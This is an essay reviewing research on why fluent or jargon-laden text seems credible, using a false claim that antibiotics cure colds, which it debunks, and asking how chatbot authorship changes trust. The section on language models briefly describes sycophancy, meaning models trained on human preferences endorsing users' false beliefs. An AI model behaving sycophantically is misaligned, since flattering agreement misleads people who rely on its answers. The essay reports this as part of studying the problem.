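# Trust in fluent, technical-sounding writing, and what happens to it when the author is a machine

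## What it means to trust a text

Trust in a text is a reader's willingness to accept a written claim without checking it. A patient who looks up a medicine usually has neither the training nor the time to check the claims about it, so they judge them by who seems to have written them and how they read. Psychologists have studied such judgments since at least the early 1950s, mostly with human speakers and authors. Machine authors have gained a mass readership only recently. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count by Chatterji and colleagues of more than 700 million weekly users, most of whose messages ask for information or practical guidance.

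Philosophers distinguish trust from trustworthiness because readers can misplace their trust. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues treat trust as a user's attitude, a willingness to accept a source's output as a means to knowledge. Trustworthiness is a property of the source, chiefly its competence at the task. Ideally the two match, and calibration is how closely they do. A well-calibrated reader relies more on a source that is right nine times in ten than on one that is right half the time.

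### A false answer about antibiotics

Suppose that someone with a cold asks whether antibiotics would help, and gets a short answer. In plain words it might read:

> Antibiotics help you get over a cold faster. They kill the germs in your nose and throat, so you feel better about two days sooner.

A technical version might read:

> Early antibacterial therapy abbreviates the symptomatic phase of acute nasopharyngitis. By reducing pathogen load in the upper respiratory mucosa, it brings forward clinical resolution by approximately 48 hours.

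The claim, the mechanism and the promised two days are the same in both, and both are wrong. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. Cochrane's *Antibiotics for the common cold, an infection of the upper respiratory tract* (2013) pooled six placebo-controlled trials with up to 1,147 participants. The risk of still having symptoms was 0.83 times as high with antibiotics as with the placebo, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.14, which includes no difference. Adults on antibiotics had 2.62 times the risk of side effects. The reviewers warn that many of the trials had flaws, partly because some participants probably had unnoticed chest or sinus infections, but they still concluded that there is no evidence of benefit.

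The claim is a useful example because so many people find it plausible. Nearly 60% of respondents believed it in a poll reported in The Japan Times' *Survey shows 60% of Japanese wrongly believe antibiotics can treat a cold* (2023). In a Eurobarometer survey from early 2022, only half of respondents knew that antibiotics do not work against viruses (Euronews, 2023). Some people act on such beliefs. In an early 2026 survey of nearly 960 American adults, about 28% admitted exaggerating or inventing symptoms to get antibiotics, most often cold-like symptoms, according to Live Science's *Nearly 30% of US adults admit to lying* (2026).

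Each wording of the answer can appear under the name of a doctor, an online shop that sells remedies (including antibiotics), or a chatbot. Two wordings and three names make six cases, and the claim is equally false in all of them. If readers who are otherwise alike respond differently, the wording or the name must be the reason. In many experiments on trust, the experimenter likewise keeps the claim fixed and varies how it is presented.

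### Fluent prose and processing fluency

The technical version is well written in that its grammar is correct and its two sentences follow in a sensible order. But it is hard to read for anyone who does not know that acute nasopharyngitis is a medical name for the common cold. People use "fluent" to mean both well written and easy to read, so the two qualities need separate names.

Fluent prose is grammatical, well-organised writing. Processing fluency is a property of the reader's experience rather than of the text, and refers to how easy a statement feels to perceive, read or understand. *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) defines it in its simplest form as the subjective experience of ease or difficulty that accompanies mental processing, whether perceiving, recalling or deciding.

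The same page can therefore be easy for one reader and hard for another. Schwarz et al. (2021), in a review of several decades of experiments, group the causes of ease under the stimulus, the context and the perceiver. The stimulus includes the text's print contrast, complexity and coherence. The context can make a sentence easier if the knowledge it requires is already in mind. The reader's native language, background knowledge and perhaps tiredness also matter. A pharmacist would understand the technical answer at a glance. Anyone would also understand a scribbled note with the words "antibiotic make cold go quick", even though it is not fluent prose.

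Readers notice that a text feels easy or hard more readily than they notice why. As Schwarz et al. point out, a text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the lighting is poor or the arguments are incoherent, and the feeling is much the same in each case. Even a reader who correctly traces the feeling to the writing has to decide what it means. In an example from Winkielman and colleagues, a reader may take ease as a sign that the writer is skilled, or that the writer is a simpleton. Likewise, the person with the cold might attribute the effort of reading the technical answer to the author's learning, or might suspect the author of hiding a simple claim behind long words. Finding out which reaction is more common would require studying readers.

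### Credibility, cues and signals

Credibility is how believable people judge a source or a message to be. Researchers usually split it into expertise, which is whether the source knows the answer, and trustworthiness, which is whether it would give that answer honestly. The doctor does well on both. The shop may employ people who understand antibiotics, but it earns money when customers believe its answer. The chatbot is harder to place, since it has no medical licence and nothing obvious to sell. Winkielman and colleagues cite work that uses a finer list, in which people look for competence, benevolence, predictability and integrity.

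Readers cannot observe any of these qualities directly. They rely on cues. A cue is any feature of a text or its source that readers use to judge it without checking the claim itself, such as a job title, a list of references or the word "mucosa". The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a set of cues for laypeople who face experts they cannot evaluate on the merits, which Heersmink and colleagues summarise:

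- the quality of the expert's arguments, including their rhetorical quality
- how well those arguments fit the expert consensus
- how other experts regard this one
- the expert's track record
- the expert's interests and biases

The last item would immediately count against the shop. The first is the easiest for good prose to satisfy. People use cues like these as part of what psychologists call epistemic vigilance, the checks they run on what others tell them.

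Readers give some cues more weight than they deserve. A signal is a cue that carries information, because reliable sources produce it more readily than unreliable ones. A cue's likelihood ratio is how often it appears with reliable sources divided by how often it appears with unreliable ones. A ratio of 4 means the cue appears four times as often with reliable sources, while a ratio of 1 means it doesn't help readers tell the two apart.

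The ratio also shows how far a cue should move a reader, because the odds that a source is reliable, once the reader has seen the cue, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{unreliable} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{reliable})}{P(\text{unreliable})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reliable})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{unreliable})}$$

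Suppose 60% of reliable health writers use correct medical terms and 15% of unreliable ones do, a ratio of 4 to 1. A reader who thought an author had a 50% chance of being reliable should raise that to 80% on seeing the terms. On a website where only one author in five is reliable, a reader should go from 20% to 50%, so the same vocabulary justifies much less confidence there. If 60% of unreliable writers also used the terms, neither reader should change their estimate. Readers may nevertheless keep responding to the vocabulary long after it has stopped being a signal of reliability, because they can't see these percentages.

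### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). After each prediction, they adjust the program's internal weights according to how far it was from the token that actually came next. To answer a question, the trained model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Nothing in this procedure checks the result against the world, so a false sentence can be as well formed as a true one. Heersmink and colleagues report that when one of them asked ChatGPT about the Mona Lisa in March 2023, it answered that "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa in 1815", some three centuries after his death. (By July it gave 1502.) After this initial training, developers refine the model in a stage called post-training. Improvements in capability increasingly depend on this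 stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review. An important part of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes formally. Human labellers compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. Developers then use the scores to steer the language model towards answers that people approve of, which are not always accurate. According to *Epistemic Traps* (2026), human preference data often favour agreement and confidently written responses over correct ones. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it.

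A chatbot may usually get the antibiotics question right. The example only requires that it can sometimes be wrong, and that its wrong answers read like its right ones.

### Four meanings of "the reader trusted it"

Researchers who ask whether readers trust a text may be measuring any of four outcomes.

Rated credibility is the score readers give the source or the message when asked, typically on a seven-point scale. Belief change is the difference between a person's stated agreement with a claim before and after reading. Reliance is acting on the advice, as when the person with the cold asks for a prescription or a laboratory participant adopts an adviser's answer.

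The ability to tell true from false is harder to measure because a single text isn't enough to test it. The researcher has to show people both true and false claims and compare how often they accept each. A reader who accepts 90% of each hasn't shown this ability, and neither has a reader who rejects everything. A reader who accepts 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones has shown some.

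One person can score differently on the four measures. Imagine a woman who reads the technical answer under the shop's name. She rates the shop's credibility 2 out of 7 because she can see that it wants to sell her something. But the part about pathogen load sounds right to her, and her agreement that antibiotics shorten colds rises from 40 to 55 out of 100. She buys nothing because she dislikes taking pills. To find out whether she can tell true answers from false ones, we would also have to show her a correct answer in the same style, which she might find just as persuasive. Her neighbour reads the same answer under the doctor's name and asks for a prescription that afternoon, but his belief change is zero because he was already certain that antibiotics cure colds.

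Jones and colleagues observed this kind of split in one of their experiments. They had 128 psychology undergraduates answer 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discuss five of them by text message with an "advisor". The advisor was in fact OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Nobody told the students which answers had been correct.

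On that fifth question, students adopted the advisor's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 89% of the time if it had always been wrong. Their confidence moved towards its answer by 46 and 45 percentage points respectively. Yet when students rated how often the advisor had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, the always-right advisor averaged 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, a statistically significant difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been dimly aware of the errors but did not act on them. They also allow that students may instead have judged the advisor by how often they had gone along with it.

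Students' ability to tell true from false depended on the question. On the fifth question, where the student had felt unsure, the advisor was no more persuasive when it argued for the true answer than for a false one. On the first, where the student had felt confident, an advisor that disagreed with the student prevailed 88% of the time with a true answer and 54% of the time with a false one. That comparison was exploratory and comes from students at a single university, but it suggests that whether readers catch an error depends a good deal on what they already know.

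So a low credibility rating for the chatbot would not show that its answer had not influenced the person with the cold, and a large change of belief would not show that the person had been gullible, since true answers change beliefs too. The six cases raise two questions. Do readers trust the technical version more than the plain one when the claim behind both is false, and if so, on which of the four outcomes? And when the author is a chatbot, are medical vocabulary and clean prose still evidence of how reliable the answer is, and if not, do readers take that into account?

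## Why statements that are easy to process seem truer

People are more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to process, even if the ease has nothing to do with what the statement claims. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed this with sentences such as "Osorno is in Chile". They presented each sentence on a white background, in a colour that made it easy or difficult to read, and asked participants whether it was true. Participants called the easy-to-read sentences true significantly more often than they would have by guessing, and the difficult ones about as often as by guessing.

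Psychologists usually explain this fluency-truth effect as follows. Clear print makes a sentence easy to process, and the reader feels that ease. She attributes the feeling to the sentence itself rather than to the print, and takes it as a sign that the sentence is true.

This process can fail at either of its last two steps. Novemsky and colleagues (2007) found that a hard-to-read typeface stopped influencing people's choices once they realised it was causing the difficulty. At the last step, readers may not take ease as a sign of truth, since ease can also make a name seem famous or an event seem frequent. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that people find repeated information both truer and more fake than new information. This suggests that ease does more than give people a warm feeling about a claim, since that feeling alone should make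 the claim seem less fake.

Wording, like print, can make a statement easier to process. *Judging Truth* (Brashier and Marsh, 2020) describes an experiment in which people found the rhyming aphorism "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more apt than a version ending in "unmasks", which means the same but doesn't rhyme. In another experiment, people found trivia claims truer when they were spoken by native speakers than by speakers with a foreign accent.

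### Repetition and belief

Most of the evidence comes from studies of repetition, which makes a statement easier to process. In the classic experiment by Hasher and colleagues (1977), participants heard forty statements and rated how true each was from 1 to 7. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false, such as one that dated the founding of the People's Republic of China to 1947. In a later session they rated forty statements, twenty of which were repeats. They rated the repeats as truer than the new statements, whether or not the repeats were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

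Begg and colleagues (1992) told participants that one voice, either the male or the female, made only true statements and that the other made only false ones. Participants later judged even the "false" voice's statements true more often than new ones, so remembering a statement and counting that as corroboration cannot be the only reason repeated statements seem truer. According to *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010), participants could not recall which voice had made a statement, but they could still feel how easily they processed it. People can also forget what a statement claimed. A week after reading that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open, people were more inclined to believe that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed.

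The effect is real but modest. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation. Their estimate is 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which researchers would usually call small. Without correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the estimate would be 0.57, according to their *Supplementary Information*. The correction seems warranted, since an earlier review found that 96% of studies on the subject reported statistically significant results. The Truth Effect Database (TED), an online collection of raw data, gives 0.70, but its maintainers call that analysis illustrative because it covers only studies that published their data.

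The effect of repetition also varies widely between people. In TED's rating-scale data, repetition raises truth judgments by an average of 8% of the scale's length, with a standard deviation between people of about 10%. If individual effects follow a bell curve, as assumed in the model, roughly one person in five finds repeated statements no truer than new ones, or less true.

*The truth about the truth*, a meta-analysis by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), describes two ways to measure the effect. The first compares a person's ratings of the same statement on first and second encounter, which is belief change in the strict sense, and here the effect was about 0.39. The second compares repeated statements with new ones in the same session, and here it was about 0.5. Neither measure shows whether people can tell true from false, since repetition can raise the ratings of truths and falsehoods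 alike.

It is also unclear how much of the repetition effect comes from ease. In two experiments with 468 participants, just telling people that a statement had appeared before made them judge it truer, although actual repetition had a larger effect. Ye and colleagues discuss another explanation, the referential theory, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between a statement's ideas, and a statement whose parts fit together in memory seems true. The two explanations are compatible, because a well-connected statement would also be easier to process.

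### People who know better

Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a statement raised participants' belief in it even when it was about a fact they knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition mattered only when people did not know the answer.

They then asked whether people consult their knowledge or their sense of ease first. Take a false statement. Let *K* be the probability that the reader retrieves the relevant fact, *F* the probability that ease leads her to answer "true", and *G* the probability that she answers "true" when she is merely guessing. If knowledge comes first, ease matters only when retrieval fails:

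$$P(\text{answers "true"}) = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

If ease comes first, she consults her knowledge only when ease has not already settled the matter:

$$P(\text{answers "true"}) = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

The two models differ most for people who know the subject well. Suppose *K* is 0.95, *G* is 0.5, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3. The chance of accepting the falsehood then rises from 2.8% to 3.3% if knowledge comes first, and from 12% to 32% if ease comes first.

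The ease-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better, but a later reanalysis found two problems with their version of the knowledge-first model. Many different combinations of *F* and *G* predict the same answers, so the data cannot determine either value. The model also assumed that people recognise falsehoods as readily as they confirm truths, although recognising a falsehood requires the extra step of noticing a mismatch. With both problems corrected, neither model clearly fitted the existing data better. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to distinguish the models, favoured the knowledge-first version. This fits Ye and colleagues' observation that repetition doesn't reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements.

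So firm knowledge probably protects people, as long as it comes to mind. Someone who once heard that antibiotics do not work on viruses has much less protection if they don't think of it while reading about colds.

### How ease comes to mean truth

People might treat ease of processing as a sign of truth because human minds are built that way, or because they learn from experience that statements that are easy to process are more often true. If they learn the connection, training should be able to reverse it.

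People normally think they have seen an item before if it is easy to process. Unkelbach (2006), in *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency*, reversed this tendency by giving participants a training phase in which the hard-to-process items were the ones that required the answer "old". Afterwards, participants were more likely to call an item old if it was hard to process than if it was easy. The reversal appeared both when he varied difficulty through colour contrast and when he had participants mentally rotate the items.

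In 2007 he extended the method to truth. Participants first saw statements that were obviously true or false, such as "A day has 24 h." and "Aluminum is heavier than gold." One group saw all the true ones in high contrast and all the false ones in low contrast, and later judged unfamiliar statements truer when they were easy to read. Another group saw the opposite pairing and later judged the hard-to-read statements truer. The reversal also carried over from print contrast to repetition. Later work by Silva and colleagues (2016) casts doubt on how far such training transfers to other kinds of ease, so people may have learned something about that particular task rather than a general rule.

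Reber and Unkelbach compare this to reading murder mysteries. An experienced reader knows that the easy, obvious solution is never right, but she doesn't apply that suspicion to a train timetable.

If people learn from everyday life to associate ease with truth, then true statements must usually feel easier to process than false ones. Five experiments with a total of 712 participants tested this. Participants found true statements easier to read than false ones, and a preregistered replication with a large sample confirmed the result. They also found correct calculations easier to read and listen to than incorrect ones. But the difference disappeared for statements whose truth they did not know, so the ease came from believing a statement was true rather than from its actual truth.

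This limitation is serious because readers most need a cue when they don't know the answer, and in those cases true statements felt no easier to read than false ones. For the many people who already think that antibiotics cure colds, the false answer may well feel easier to read than a correct one.

### When ease is a reasonable cue

Reber and Unkelbach nevertheless argue that people are often justified in relying on ease of processing to judge truth. They follow the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Reber and Unkelbach count a process as reliable if it does better than chance, meaning that more than half of the beliefs it produces are true.

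The argument rests on Bayes' theorem, which also underlies the earlier odds calculation for cues. Suppose that 70 of every 100 statements a person meets are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones are easy to process. Then 42 statements are both true and easy, and 12 are false and easy. An easy statement is true with probability 42/54, or 0.78, and a hard one with probability 28/46, or 0.61. Ease is a signal of truth here because true statements are 1.5 times as likely as false ones to be easy, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

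Now suppose that 60% of the false statements are easy to process, the same share as of the true ones. The number of easy false statements rises from 12 to 18, and an easy statement is true with probability 42/60, or 0.70, the same as a hard one. A reader who trusts easy statements is still right most of the time, but only because most statements are true. This happens when a skilled liar or a language model writes false statements as clearly as true ones.

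Reber and Unkelbach's main argument assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, so the result depends only on the proportion of statements that are true. Their conclusion holds whenever that proportion is above half. But under this assumption, ease adds no information, and a person would be equally justified in believing the hard statements they had encountered. To show that people should believe easy statements more than hard ones, the argument also requires true statements to be easier to process than false ones.

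Reber and Unkelbach give some reasons to think that true statements are easier to process. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and countless wrong ones, so people should meet the correct figure more often than any particular error. True statements should also cohere with one another, which makes them easier to process. These reasons are plausible for the height of a pyramid but weaker when a single falsehood has become popular, an exception they allow for. For example, people probably hear "Antibiotics cure colds" more often than any particular correct sentence about rhinoviruses.

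The proportion of true statements also depends on which statements one counts. Reber and Unkelbach count only those a person has encountered, and they assume that most of these are true because speakers usually say what they believe. They concede that nobody has measured the proportion directly. A reviewer of their paper considered the case where one counts every possible statement and only one in a thousand is true. Even if a third of the true statements and only one in a thousand of the false ones were easy to process, an easy statement would be true only about a quarter of the time.

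Nor does a justified cue make people very accurate. In one experiment, students judged about 59% of repeated statements true. Rounding that to 60%, Reber and Unkelbach calculate how often a person would be right if 90% of fluent statements were true:

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

That is better than a coin toss, but someone who answered "true" every time would be right 90% of the time. The calculation supports relying on ease when there is nothing better to go on, but it gives little reason to prefer ease to knowledge of the subject or the source.

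### When the effect weakens or reverses

Ease of processing affects how true a statement seems most when it stands out from the statements around it. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) found that statements in high-contrast text seemed truer than those in low-contrast text only when the contrast differed from that of the preceding statements. Likewise, repetition has its largest effect when repeated statements appear among new ones. This may explain why Dechêne and colleagues found a larger effect when comparing repeated statements with new ones than when comparing ratings of the same statements before and after repetition.

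Attention and motivation also affect how much repetition makes a statement seem true. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement In and Out of a Deep Processing Context*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) asked 113 undergraduates to rate the truth of statements either spontaneously or carefully, some while keeping a string of characters in mind. Repeated statements averaged 5.73 out of 7 and new ones 4.28, a gap of 1.45 points. The gap was 1.03 points among those who judged carefully with nothing else to remember.

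Print colour mattered much less. In a second experiment with 62 students, high- and low-contrast statements both had an overall average truth rating of 4.22. The careful participants with free attention rated the high-contrast statements as less true. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest that these participants noticed the colours, suspected a bias and overcorrected. The researchers did not record which statements were true, so nobody knows whether the careful participants were also more accurate.

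Mood can also matter. In one experiment, people who had watched sad film clips judged claims in an easy-to-read font no truer than claims in a difficult one. Information about the source can cancel the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.43 when participants get no indication of whether a statement is true. When the experimenter marks the source as unreliable, the estimate is −0.21, with an interval that just includes zero. This second estimate rests on only 16 effect sizes, and the benefit of marking the source may depend on whether people remember the source when they judge the statement.

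Most experiments on repetition repeat trivia word for word within a single session, and most participants are people a Western university could easily recruit. *That's just like, your opinion, man* cites demonstrations that the effect extends to social and political opinions, fake news headlines and claims about COVID-19. But a participant rating forty unrelated sentences has less at stake than a patient deciding whether to ask for a prescription.

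### From print and repetition to prose

The colour experiments show that ease can influence belief by itself, because the words stay the same. But the effect of colour disappears easily, so the experiments are weak evidence of how strongly prose style influences belief. Readers who notice pale print can blame it for the difficulty of reading, but it is less clear that they should disregard the difficulty of a confusing sentence, because the writer may have a poor grasp of the subject.

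Repetition may be a better comparison, since it makes the meaning as well as the print easier to process. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest that people consider this ease of understanding a legitimate basis for judging truth, which would explain why careful judgment only partly removed its effect. Good prose also makes meaning easier to grasp, but a reader seeing a well-written claim for the first time has no memory of it, so the 0.37 estimate applies to repetition, not clear writing. The rhyme experiment is a closer comparison because it varied the wording while keeping the meaning, but it tested aphorisms, which differ greatly from a page of medical advice.

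Experimenters typically alternate easy and hard sentences, whereas an author usually keeps to one style throughout an article. If ease has to stand out to make a statement seem truer, a uniformly clear article might gain little credibility from its clarity. It could gain more if the reader had just struggled through a harder article or had expected the subject to be difficult. Whittlesea and Williams (1998) found something similar with invented words such as "HENSION", which are surprisingly easy to read for non-words. People were more likely to think they had already seen these than ordinary words, even though they processed the ordinary words faster.

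These results allow a tentative prediction about the two answers on antibiotics. If only ease of reading mattered, a reader without medical training should find the plain answer truer, because the terminology makes the technical one harder to follow. The difference would probably be small, and it should be largest when she sees both together. A pharmacist who reads both with equal ease should find neither truer, and should in any case know that both are false.

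## When technical language makes a text more convincing, and when it does not

Some experiments have found that technical language makes a text less convincing. This is what we would expect if people are more inclined to believe what they find easy to process, because most readers find technical language hard. In other experiments, people preferred the version with technical terms, even though the terms added nothing to the argument. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked people to judge and in how good the text was before they added jargon.

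### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known evidence that technical language makes a text more convincing comes from Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), who studied how people judge explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it too. The researchers' good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. Their bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know. This is circular because it only restates the finding.

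The researchers then made a second version of each explanation, good or bad, by adding that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. The addition is irrelevant, since knowing which part of the brain is active during an error doesn't tell us why people make it. They did the same for 17 other findings, so they could see how the added neuroscience affected good and bad explanations separately.

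Participants rated how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to +3. The 81 novices and the 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class rated bad explanations higher when these included irrelevant neuroscience. The 48 neuroscience experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower with the irrelevant neuroscience than without it. All three groups still preferred good explanations to bad ones overall.

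However, the explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and length is a cue in its own right. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) cites several studies in which people preferred longer explanations, and one in which they preferred explanations that merely added an empty label. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated length from content by writing long and short versions of every explanation, with and without neuroscience. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Each therefore made its own difference of about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, while the difference between good and bad explanations was about 0.7 points. (The paper's abstract gives 322, 255 and 159 participants for its three experiments,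 but its method sections give 381, 260 and 170.)

In their next experiment, participants saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or called them equal. They chose the good one 64% of the time when neither contained neuroscience, 72% when both did, and 52% when only the bad one did. So neuroscience made people, and undergraduates in particular, worse at telling a good explanation from a bad one, as well as raising ratings in general. Many participants mentioned the brain when they justified their choices, and in 84% of those comments they counted it in an explanation's favour. One person wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff".

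The third experiment compared explanations that used technical phrases, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe", with explanations that used simpler ones, such as "brain scans" and "visual area". People found both kinds more satisfying than explanations without neuroscience, and the technical phrases made no further difference. This suggests that people were responding to the mention of the brain rather than to difficult words, though the comparison is a little weak because the researchers reused the no-neuroscience group from their first experiment.

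Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, analysed online ratings from 430 people with a wide range of expertise, well short of the 1,000 they had planned. Adding neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings most among people with the least expertise. The researchers assumed in their model that this benefit declines steadily as expertise grows. The model's coefficients imply that the benefit disappears somewhere between a degree in natural sciences and a PhD in neuroscience, then becomes a penalty. The 2008 study had found that bad explanations gained more than good ones, but this study did not. Ratings varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations.

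They also report a classroom exercise that 887 students completed between 2008 and 2022. The students rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest, but the exercise covered only one phenomenon, the curse of knowledge, and the results varied considerably from year to year.

A meta-analysis cited by Väth and colleagues pooled 60 experiments on neuroscience explanations and brain images. The estimated average effect on laypeople was a Hedges' g of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), smaller than the estimate of 0.37 for repetition. The true average may be lower still, because the pattern of results suggests that some small studies that found no effect remain unpublished.

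### Brain images, basic sciences and a stray equation

Psychologists also thought for a time that pictures of the brain were especially persuasive. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that people thought better of the scientific reasoning in an article when a brain image accompanied it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this result and failed, so they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 participants. When they combined their data with the original data, the estimated benefit was a negligible 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed this and other research and found little support for the idea that brain images have an undue influence. They also argue that an image can persuade people legitimately, through the information it conveys.

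An image may still have some influence when people can compare material with and without one. Schweitzer and colleagues (2013) found a moderate benefit from a brain image (a standardised difference of 0.5) when participants had just seen similar material without one. Participants who saw the image first rated the material about equally with and without it. The effect of ease of processing also depends on comparison.

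The appeal of neuroscience text has held up, unlike that of neuroscience images, and it extends to other sciences. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that people prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, even when the reference is logically irrelevant. For example, chemistry can make a biological explanation more appealing, as neuroscience can for a psychological one. The preference is understandable because many good explanations do work this way, but an irrelevant reference to chemistry only makes an explanation resemble them.

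Both answers about antibiotics have this form. The technical one refers to "reducing pathogen load", and the plain one says that antibiotics "kill the germs in your nose and throat". If people respond to the underlying process and not to the vocabulary, as the 2015 experiments suggest, mentioning germs should add as much to the plain answer's persuasiveness as mentioning pathogen load adds to the technical one's.

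Mathematics can impress people too. Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. He had given one of them an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. On average, people rated an abstract more highly when it contained the equation, though those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

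### Needlessly long words and easy texts

Oppenheimer (2006) tested whether long words make a writer seem intelligent, a strategy most undergraduates in his survey said they had used. He replaced many of the words in graduate school applicants' personal statements with longer synonyms from a thesaurus, and readers were less willing to admit those applicants. Since thesaurus words often fit badly, he also simplified a dissertation abstract that was full of long words, and readers judged its author to be more intelligent.

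The difficulty readers had with the texts statistically accounted for the effect of complexity, as one would expect if ease of processing were responsible. A hard-to-read typeface also made authors seem less intelligent. But when the print was faint because the printer was obviously low on toner, readers overcorrected for the difficulty and judged the author more favourably. Some careful participants overcorrected in a similar way for coloured print in the experiments on truth.

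Genuine jargon can also make people resist a message. Bullock, Shulman and colleagues (2019) had 650 adults read three paragraphs about new technologies, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Half of them read versions with jargon, and the rest read versions without it. Those who read jargon found the paragraphs harder to process, resisted them more and were less supportive of the technologies. Shulman thinks that people who struggle with a text begin to argue against it. The experiment shows that jargon reduced support, but the evidence that it did so by making the text harder to process and increasing resistance comes from participants' reports of their own reactions.

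Explaining the jargon didn't solve the problem. According to the website We Rep STEM, which reported on a later paper from the same project, Shulman thinks specialised words make people feel they don't belong, so they decide the message is not for them before they see a definition. If she is right, the harm from jargon is partly social, and defining the terms will remove only some of it.

In experiments published in 2012, Scharrer and colleagues had people without medical training read arguments for a health claim in either an easy or a difficult version. People agreed more with the claim after reading the easy version, and were more willing to rely on their own judgment of it. In a 2017 study, the researchers used real articles and found that laypeople agreed more with articles written for the general public than with articles written for experts, and were more confident in their judgments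 of the articles for the public. Real articles differ in more than vocabulary, so jargon may not be the only reason for the 2017 result.

More agreement isn't necessarily better. An easy text can help someone understand a true claim, but it can also make them feel able to settle a question that requires a specialist. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, ask whether the common advice to avoid jargon has this drawback. In the antibiotics example, the plain answer could persuade someone to ask for a prescription, while the technical one might lead them to ask a pharmacist, who would tell them the answer was wrong.

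### When obscurity passes for depth

Difficulty can help an author. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber asks why readers sometimes admire a thinker whose work they can't understand. He argues that people assume any message addressed to them will be worth the effort of interpreting it. If a stranger's text is hard and yields nothing, the reader can conclude that it was not worth reading. But a reader who is already convinced of the author's brilliance may decide that the text is profound and that the failure to understand it is her own.

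Sperber thinks that this can escalate in a group, because each admirer takes the others' admiration as evidence that the author is worth the effort. Those who have spent years on the texts have a reason to defend them, and newcomers hear their praise before reading the texts themselves. The author's reputation can then keep growing even if nobody has understood the texts well enough to check whether it is deserved.

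Sperber argued for the guru effect but didn't test it experimentally. A test would present the same ideas in clear and obscure versions, under both an admired name and an unknown one. If he is right, obscurity should help the admired author and harm the unknown one. Oppenheimer ran a fairly similar experiment with two translations of a passage by Descartes. Readers judged the author more intelligent when they read the simpler translation, whether or not they knew who he was. This is weak evidence against the guru effect, because neither translation was impenetrable and students may not revere Descartes in the way Sperber has in mind.

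Readers can find nonsense deep even without a famous name or trust in its author. Pennycook and colleagues (2015) found that people saw some profundity in grammatical sentences that a program had assembled at random from buzzwords. People with weaker verbal and numerical skills, and those less inclined to reflect, were more susceptible. Sperber's proposal that trust increases the effect remains a conjecture. If he is right, "acute nasopharyngitis" might seem learned when it comes from a doctor but evasive when it comes from the online shop.

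### Jargon and the gaps in an explanation

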